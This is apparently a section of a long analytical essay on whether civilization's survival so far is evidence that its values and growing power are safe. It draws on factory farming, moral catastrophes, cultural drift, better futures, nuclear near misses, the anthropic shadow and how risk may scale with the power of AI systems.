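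Vitamin D in feed let farmers keep chickens indoors all year, and antibiotics let them crowd more birds together. Breeders then selected for fast growth. When researchers at the University of Alberta gave the same feed to chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed, the older breed weighed about 0.9 kilograms after eight weeks and the newer one 4.2 kilograms. The industry measures success by cheap meat, which leaves out the comfort of the birds, many of which grow too heavy to walk easily. The belief that people may eat animals is ancient, but technology has greatly expanded how people act on it.

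How bad this is depends on the moral standing of animals, which remains in dispute. Williams considers the possibility that killing is wrong in proportion to how conscious the victim is. On that view, if a pig were a hundredth as conscious as a person, killing 100 million pigs a year in the United States would be as bad as killing a million people a year. If pigs had no moral standing, the killing would not matter in itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering that animal farming causes may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being, though someone who gives a chicken's pain very little weight could reasonably disagree.

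Concern for animals has grown as animal farming has expanded. Jeremy Bentham asked in 1789 whether animals could suffer, and the European Union has banned the barest cages for laying hens since 2012. If Bentham was right to ask, some people understood the problem well before farming reached its present scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much past progress came from groups who protested or went on strike on their own behalf. Chickens cannot do this, so their case lacks whatever part revolt played in the abolition of slavery.

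### Wrongs that a society does not recognize

Williams thinks factory farming is only one of many practices that might turn out to be terribly wrong. The first of his two arguments is inductive. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs that many of its members sincerely thought were right, so today's societies probably do the same. The Romans, for example, were proud that they had abolished human sacrifice, unlike the "barbarians", but they still crucified people and owned slaves. Williams argues that people today are in much the same position, since they can see how much their values have improved but not how much they still need to.

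Laplace's rule of succession is one way to test the induction. If all *n* societies examined so far had some property, and nothing else distinguishes the next one, the rule gives it a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of having the property too. With 100 societies, that is 99%. But societies inherit their values from one another, so they are not 100 separate tests. If they amount to only three independent tests, the chance is still 80%.

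The weak point is the assumption that nothing else distinguishes the next society. Many countries now have free presses, universal schooling and votes for groups that earlier societies excluded, which should help expose mistakes. Williams accepts that the pattern could end one day, but expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, and Williams's own parents grew up under racial segregation.

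The induction needs only a few secure judgments about the past, such as that slavery was wrong, so it can use present values to judge past societies and still cast doubt on present values without undermining itself. If a society were mistaken in condemning something as important as slavery, that would itself be a grave error and a reason to doubt its values. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) similarly treats past improvement as both good and bad news, because people who are still improving have probably not finished.

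Williams's other argument relies on probability rather than history. Suppose people are 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as imprisoning so many people or giving so little aid to the poor, is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that at least one is mistaken is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. That chance would be only 5% if the judgments were all right or all wrong together, and 75% if no two could be wrong at once. Some of the possible errors do exclude one another, since a country cannot punish the same crimes both far too harshly and far too leniently.

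Those opposite errors make it hard to play it safe. Williams therefore recommends faster intellectual progress and institutions that are easy to change, and thinks this could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. In 1861 the US Congress tried to make slavery harder to abolish by passing the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently prevented the federal government from abolishing it, but too few states ratified the amendment. Williams admits that extreme measures to speed up progress, such as giving up privacy, could themselves be mistakes that people later need to reverse.

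### Whether life has improved

Even if nobody can measure moral knowledge directly, it may be possible to find out whether people's lives have improved. In his 2021 blog series *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Holden Karnofsky argues that most evidence of improvement covers only the last few centuries. In the part of Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that makes the case for progress, only six of the 73 charts begin before 1700. Karnofsky found no comprehensive study of all of human history, and put together a tentative account from the available data.

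| Period | Karnofsky's best guess | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 10,000 BCE | Worse than today, but better than early farming | Archaeology and studies of recent foragers |
| The spread of farming | Life got worse, with more hierarchy and slavery and perhaps twice the rate of violent death | Mostly comparisons between types of society |
| From early farming to about 1300 | Unknown | Child deaths and height look flat where there are data |
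| 1300–1800 | Some improvement, at least in Europe | Court records, incomes and bans on torture |
| Since 1800 | Rapid improvement, to the best level ever | Good data on poverty, hunger, health and education |

Much is still unknown about how quality of life has changed. Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* lists 16 aspects of life between the start of farming and 1800 and marks the trend in eight as unknown, including mental health, friendship and whether people found their lives meaningful. Estimates of how many people were enslaved are very rough, and better ones could change the overall assessment. Even since 1800, Karnofsky found little sign of improvement in mental health and no good long-run data on job satisfaction. The summary chart of quality of life relies mainly on income per person, with a bonus for foragers that Karnofsky calls somewhat arbitrary.

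The historical record gives the survival argument mixed support. The last 200 years have been very good for people, though Karnofsky thinks they have been very bad for animals. But incomes and technical abilities also seem to have grown between the start of farming and about the year 0, with no clear benefit to health. Karnofsky finds it quite plausible that for thousands of years people became richer and more powerful without becoming better off. If so, the evidence that more power usually improves life comes mainly from the last 200 years.

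### Values that selection no longer tests

Hanson thinks this good period has weakened the process that made it possible. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to cultural evolution, in which people copy one another's habits and groups with harmful habits die out or lose ground. This works only if there are many different cultures and selection acts on them faster than their circumstances and values change.

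According to Hanson, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures existed three hundred years ago, and war, famine and disease frequently destroyed the ones that went wrong. Since then, nation-states have absorbed most of these cultures, and elites around the world have come to share a single culture. Circumstances now change much faster, and activists deliberately change values for reasons that have little to do with a culture's survival. Selection on business methods is still strong, because a firm that adopts a bad one loses money, but selection on shared norms about marriage, work or education is weak, because cultures hardly ever die now. Hanson concludes that these norms have probably been drifting in harmful directions, and gives falling birth rates as the clearest sign.

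Hanson expects that if current trends continue, the world's population and economy will shrink, innovation will stop, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually replace today's dominant culture. A group of 2 million that doubled every 20 years would reach 8 billion in about 240 years, but it is uncertain whether any group could sustain that growth and keep its children from leaving.

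*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, finds the forecast about innovation the weakest part of the argument. The economist whose model Hanson cites says its results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson replies that Boyd overlooks the relevant economics. AI could also make up for a shortage of researchers, as Hanson accepts, but it would not by itself restore cultural variety.

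The essay also criticizes the argument as suspiciously circular. Hanson wants to save things that modern people value from cultures that would discard them, but attachment to modern values is part of what stops selection from working. A culture can also survive selection without being good. Many of the farming societies that survived centuries of war and famine kept slaves. Abolitionists were activists of the kind Hanson describes, and most people are glad they did not wait for slaveholding cultures to die out.

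Hanson answers that maladaptive cultures disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs a culture that lasts. A lasting culture is necessary for that goal but not sufficient. The argument is also little help in deciding how to restore selection, since reviving poverty, war and disease would, as Hanson says, do severe harm.

### How much a surviving civilization could miss

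MacAskill argues that survival is a low standard for a civilization. He rates futures on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the "best feasible" future, which would come about if things went exceptionally well. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives is worth 0.1 on average. Making survival certain would add 20% × 0.1, or 0.02, to the expected value. Raising every future in which humanity survives to 1 would add 80% × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

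The argument therefore depends on whether 0.1 is reasonable. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might be, because the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum. If happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of other beings multiply, a serious flaw in one of them can remove nearly all of a future's value. The table gives each future a score between 0 and 1 on five such factors.

| Future | Scores | Average | Product |
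|---|---|---|---|
| Very good in every respect | Five of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Very good with one terrible flaw | Four of 0.9 and one of 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Mediocre in every respect | Five of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Such a flaw may not be obvious to the people living with it. A rich and free society might own billions of conscious digital beings and treat them as ordinary software. Power could also bring out disagreements that hardly matter now. Someone who thinks only happiness counts and someone who thinks people should get what they want both favor better health care today. If they could design new kinds of minds, they might want completely different futures. This resembles the dispute over whether value is fragile, except that here human values may also be wrong.

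The product model cannot represent a future with so much suffering that extinction would have been better, because none of its factors can fall below zero.

The main reply is that many good futures are close to one another in value. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "easygoing" view. They test it on a "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion people live happily and do almost anything they like without harming others, and animals suffer very little. Many people would think such a world had achieved most of what matters.

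Whether understanding of values has kept pace with power depends partly on scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a civilization that filled only our galaxy would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what might be possible. A nearly ideal future is easy to reach only if value levels off, so that beyond some point more good things add little. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that leveling off is not enough. If goods and harms level off separately, a civilization spread across 10²² stars could lose more than half its value by devoting one part in 10²² of its resources to harm. A nearly ideal future becomes easy to reach if harms are subtracted from goods before value levels off, but then a tiny change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one, which they find implausible.

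MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their own conclusion is hard to believe too. It implies that a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction can be better than a guaranteed wonderful future. Anyone confident that this is false has a reason to reject the theories that imply it. They also consider someone who divides their confidence equally among three theories. On a scale where 1 is the best feasible value, one theory rates the common-sense utopia close to 0 and the other two rate it at 0.8, so a simple average gives about 0.53. Other ways of combining the theories favor taking large risks for something better, and philosophers have not agreed on which way is right.

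People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build airplanes by aiming for the ones that can. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to agree on the correct values and aim for them, and place more hope in bargains between people with different values. Because of these considerations, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's value, if civilization survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

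A low score can also sound worse than it is. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse stressed that a future scoring near zero could still be far better than the present world. A reader asked why anyone should aim for a distant ideal they will probably miss when they could keep improving the society they have. Steady improvement would help with known problems such as poverty, but a society can improve on everything it measures while a wrong it does not recognize gets worse.

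### The word "tolerated"

In the survival argument, anything short of an irrecoverable catastrophe counts as tolerated. By that standard, civilization tolerated slavery for thousands of years and is tolerating factory farming now. But people ordinarily use the word for something they have noticed and decided to put up with. Enslaved people never agreed to put up with slavery, and most of those who profited from it did not see it as a problem.

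This standard also does not distinguish between wrong goals and wrong values. An AI system that perfectly understood and permanently enforced the wishes of Congress in 1861 would have been aligned with the legislators who passed the Corwin Amendment. By this standard, the result would count as an irrecoverable catastrophe because people could never change it, not because millions of them were enslaved. An AI system whose values differed from those of that Congress might have been better or worse. Flawed human values therefore do not make misalignment safe, but they mean agreement with present values is not enough.

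If the easygoing view is right, a free and prosperous civilization might achieve most of what matters despite many imperfections, so "tolerated" could mean something close to "good enough". But survival does not guarantee freedom or prosperity. Many people have lived without either in societies that survived long enough to have descendants.

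## How much survival so far can prove

Even if survival is a low standard, a long record of it might be good evidence that civilization will keep surviving. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same record would have been in a more dangerous world. If civilization would probably have survived this long in a dangerous world too, its survival is only weak evidence that our world is safe.

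### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of a nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 81 years | Chance of none in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 44% | 37% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.003% |

The record of years without nuclear war is strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, who tries to estimate the risk only to the nearest factor of ten, cites it in calling that figure almost surely too high. But the record is only about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1% a year as if it is 1%. Someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely should now be about 68% confident in the lower one. That leaves a lot of doubt about the next century, in which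 the chance of a nuclear war is about 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher. The record would have to reach about 330 years to be 20 times as likely at the lower rate.

Statisticians often report a 95% upper limit, which here is the yearly risk that would leave civilization only a 5% chance of surviving this long. For 81 years of survival, that limit is about 3.6%. The actual risk could be far lower, because this figure is an upper limit and not an estimate.

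The risk has surely varied from year to year, so the limit applies to something like its average. A record without war can therefore include a year when the risk was very high. If the chance of war was one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in every other year, the world still had a 62% chance of reaching 2026 without war.

Most nuclear wars would also leave survivors who could rebuild, so the yearly risk of extinction through nuclear war must be lower than the yearly risk of nuclear war itself. We cannot tell from the record how much lower it is.

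### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

The record for natural hazards is about 2,500 times as long. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to put an upper bound on the combined risk from asteroids, volcanoes and every other natural cause, including those nobody has thought of. If the extinction rate is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). The paper calculates how high *μ* would have to be for humanity's survival to be a tenth or a millionth as likely as it would be at a very low rate.

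| Track record | Yearly limit, a tenth as likely | Yearly limit, a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

By the 95% standard used above for nuclear war, 200,000 years gives a limit of about 1 in 67,000.

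Other evidence supports these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a high estimate of the extinction rate for mammals is below two per species per million years. Asteroids at least five kilometers wide strike about once every 6 million years. By one estimate, large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, which is close to the weakest limit, but most probably could not kill everyone. People in South Africa thrived before and after an enormous eruption 74,000 years ago.

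### A submarine and a satellite

Near misses might reveal more about nuclear risk than the absence of war does. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above it, shone searchlights and fired their cannons, while destroyers cut across its path. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun. He called for the crew to dive urgently and prepare the torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and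 the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The evidence for this story is imperfect. The people who reported the order did not witness the exchange on the tower, and one of them commanded a different submarine. In his only public account, in 1997, Arkhipov avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo or his own role. But he said that a commander in Savitsky's position could have dived instinctively and then, believing he was at war, used his weapons.

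The other famous case is a false alarm on September 26, 1983, when Soviet satellites appeared to detect an American missile launch and then four more. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, mainly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual. Russia Matters reports that investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds, and that programmers rewrote the software.

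At least three levels of command above Petrov could also have prevented the nuclear war that people often credit him with preventing. Soviet forces had mostly prepared to retaliate after an attack, not to launch on a warning, and Soviet leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. Still, Petrov could not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the alarm.

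### Luck or safeguards

Suppose there have been ten near misses since 1945. The yearly risk then depends on how likely each one was to end in war.

| Chance that a near miss leads to war | Chance of surviving all ten | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.2% |
| 26% | 5% | 3.2% |

The bottom row is the 95% upper limit, and it hardly improves on the 3.6% from counting years. Near misses therefore add much evidence only if people can judge from the details of each case how close it came to disaster. Researchers disagree about whether they can.

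Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who led a large European research project on nuclear weapons, thinks luck was essential to avoiding nuclear disaster. His team looked for cases in which something outside anyone's control, such as a technical failure or a breach of protocol, prevented a disaster. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a European Commission summary of the project, quotes him as saying that deterrence alone does not explain the absence of unwanted nuclear explosions. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), an earlier report he co-wrote, found that individuals had averted disaster several times by using their own judgment, often against orders or protocol. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous.

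The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reads the same history as evidence of caution. In *How Relevant is Nuclear Deterrence Today?*, Tertrais (2015) calls the claim that the world has been lucky either metaphorical or unverifiable. He notes that two kinds of sensor must confirm an American alert before officials decide whether to contact political leaders. He also recalls that the strategist Fred Iklé predicted in 1973 that deterrence would probably fail before the end of the century. Tertrais dismisses Hellman's earlier estimate of a 1% yearly risk as only allegedly scientific. In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been prudent.

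Accidents with the weapons themselves give Tertrais some support. In 1980 a worker at a missile silo in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that punctured a fuel tank. The fuel later exploded and threw the 740-ton silo door 600 feet, but the warhead did not detonate. Arms Control Wonk (2019) notes that none of the many serious accidents involving nuclear weapons caused a nuclear explosion, and discusses whether luck could explain this. If 30 accidents had each carried a 10% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of none would have been only 4%, so a long series of accidents without one is evidence that the safety devices work.

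That evidence does not apply to crises, which are fewer and depend on people's decisions. Tertrais accepts the Cuban crisis, and perhaps Israel's 1973 war, as exceptions. His argument also relies largely on the restraint of political leaders, but the danger on B-59 came from a captain they could not reach. Luck can sometimes be verified. A rule that requires two sensors exists to stop false alarms and will still be there for the next one, whereas the signaling officer was on the stairway for reasons unrelated to preventing a nuclear war.

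People can learn from near misses, as the Soviet programmers did, which may make later ones less likely. But the submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years, and Petrov's alarm stayed secret until the 1990s. Outsiders could not learn from either at the time, and there may be other cases they still do not know about.

### The anthropic shadow

Extinction poses a further problem because it would leave nobody to record it. Any people who examine their own past will find that nothing has wiped them out, whether the risk was high or low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who rely on the historical record will therefore systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that destroy observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions.

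In one of their examples, a volcanic disaster has a 50% chance of occurring in each period and a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets face this risk for one period. A volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those. People remain on 550 planets in total, and one in 11 of those has had an eruption. Survivors who take their own history at face value will on average conclude that eruptions are 5.5 times rarer than they are. The forum post *What is the reasoning behind the anthropic shadow effect* explains this as a claim about averages, since observers are more likely to exist after unusually quiet periods.

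If a kind of disaster always killed everyone, no surviving planet would have one in its history, however likely such disasters were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates of such risks that are based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors will probably see if the true rate is one half, but people looking at their own past are trying to infer the rate from what they have seen. Their evidence includes their own survival, which would have been unlikely if the rate were high.

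Suppose people have recorded one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether their world is dangerous, with eruptions in half of all periods, or calm, with eruptions in one period out of 11. An eruption again leaves survivors 10% of the time.

| | Dangerous world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors have recorded exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
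| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Among survivors, a record of one eruption is about four times as likely in the dangerous world, which is the "anthropic shadow" that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival is about 280 times as likely in the calm world. Together, the evidence favors the calm world by about 72 to one. The odds would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone, so people can ignore the shadow and count eruptions. The forum post *Against anthropic shadow* reached this conclusion in 2022, though its author was extremely uncertain about it. The post imagines a planet whose sky is more likely to be blue if catastrophes are rare. If its inhabitants correct for the bias in their history, given their blue sky, they must also treat the blue sky as evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two adjustments cancel.

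### What the answer assumes about observers

The shadow reappears if people take their own existence for granted before comparing the two worlds. They then leave out the first row of the table, and the evidence favors the dangerous world by four to one.

Thomas compares the evidence from humanity's survival with two ways of studying diet. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet learns little from finding that none of them has died of a heart attack. If the researcher instead chose ten young people on the diet at random and all of them lived to 100, that would be impressive evidence for the diet. Humanity's survival is informative only if it resembles the second study.

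Thomas argues that people on Earth can treat its survival as evidence that deadly volcanic eruptions are rare. He imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She could have looked at Earth and found it dead, so its survival is clearly evidence for her. Jack, who lives on Earth, could not have made that discovery. But he and Jill can know all the same facts about Earth's history, including that both of them exist. Jack differs only in knowing that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate of the risk. So if Jill should conclude that the risk is low, Jack should too.

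This argument depends on what people should believe before they know who they are, and philosophers have two standard assumptions about that. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if chance had picked them from all the observers who ever exist. The *self-indication assumption* adds that their existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. Suppose one possible universe contains a billion people over its whole history and another contains a trillion, and someone learns that they are among the first billion. Under self-sampling alone, learning this favors the smaller universe by 1,000 to one. Self-indication favors the larger universe by 1,000 to one before they learn this, so the two effects cancel.

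Self-sampling can therefore make people more pessimistic about the future, because early extinction would keep the total number of people small. This argument is different from the anthropic shadow. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the shadow disappears under both assumptions. Thomas prefers not to rely on either assumption. He thinks people who know the chance of an event should believe it to that degree. Otherwise, even their expectations about a coin toss could depend on how many people would be born as a result. He expects this step to be controversial.

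The dispute makes little practical difference to the limits on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recalculated those limits, taking the existence of observers as given. When they assumed that the ability to study the past arises by chance in a single step, the limits rose by less than a factor of two, however improbable the step. The increase is small because observers in a very dangerous world would usually look back on a short past, and humanity's is long. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, the few that became scientific would mostly do so within about 1,000 years.

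The limits fail only if science could not have developed much sooner than it did. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species that can date its own fossils will find that it has survived at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed schedule implausible, partly because some Africans were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks that even a fixed schedule would not matter, because surviving that long would still be far more likely if the risk were low.

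Selection matters even less for nuclear war, because most of the wars that people fear would leave many survivors who would know about them. The 81-year record is weak evidence because it is short.

### From one level of power to another

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. Technology can also make an old hazard worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack, or air travel might spread a disease that would once have died out locally.

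A statistician in 1944 could have used 200,000 years of human survival to put the yearly risk of extinction below 1 in 67,000. Eighteen years later, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, Kennedy's lower figure implies a risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, about 22 times the statistician's limit. Kennedy's odds and the 1-in-1,000 figure are both guesses, but the 1944 calculation could not have ruled them out, because it included no information about nuclear weapons.

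The same problem arises with optimization power. Survival at one level of power limits how high the risk could plausibly be at that level. Estimating the risk at a higher level requires an assumption about how risk changes with power. If the yearly risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe were now 0.1%, and the institutions or machines pursuing imperfect goals became ten times as powerful, the new yearly risk would depend on that assumption.

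| Assumption about risk | Yearly risk at ten times the power | Chance of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to power | 0.01% | 99% |
| Does not depend on power | 0.1% | 92% |
| Rises in proportion to power | 1% | 44% |
| Rises with the square of power | 10% | 0.02% |

Every row of the table has the same past, so past survival, however long, cannot show which row is right. Risk can also change abruptly. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the small networks' behavior did not show that a larger one would block the ramp. Similarly, the early rise in the inverted U does not show that a decline will follow. The table is not evidence for pessimism either, since the top row could be correct if restraints grow faster than power, or if more capable systems better understand what people want.

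Part of the record may also be irrelevant because civilization was much less powerful then. If power doubles every 20 years, civilization has had at least half its current power for only the last 20 years. Surviving 20 years puts a 95% upper confidence limit of about 14% on the annual risk of collapse, and surviving a single year puts the limit at 95%. Survival has therefore not yet shown that the risk is small, although a high limit does not mean that the risk is large.

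*Extinction of the human species* (2025) predicts that further breakthroughs will make still more devastating weapons possible, and warns that new technology could also cause accidental disasters. Waiting to see whether each new level of power is safe would take far too long, because it takes about 300 years of survival to bring the 95% upper limit on annual risk down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. Developers can get evidence about small failures much faster by testing thousands of copies of an AI system at once, but civilization as a whole gets only one trial. Confidence that a much more powerful system is safe therefore has to come mainly from evidence about its goals and the restraints on it.
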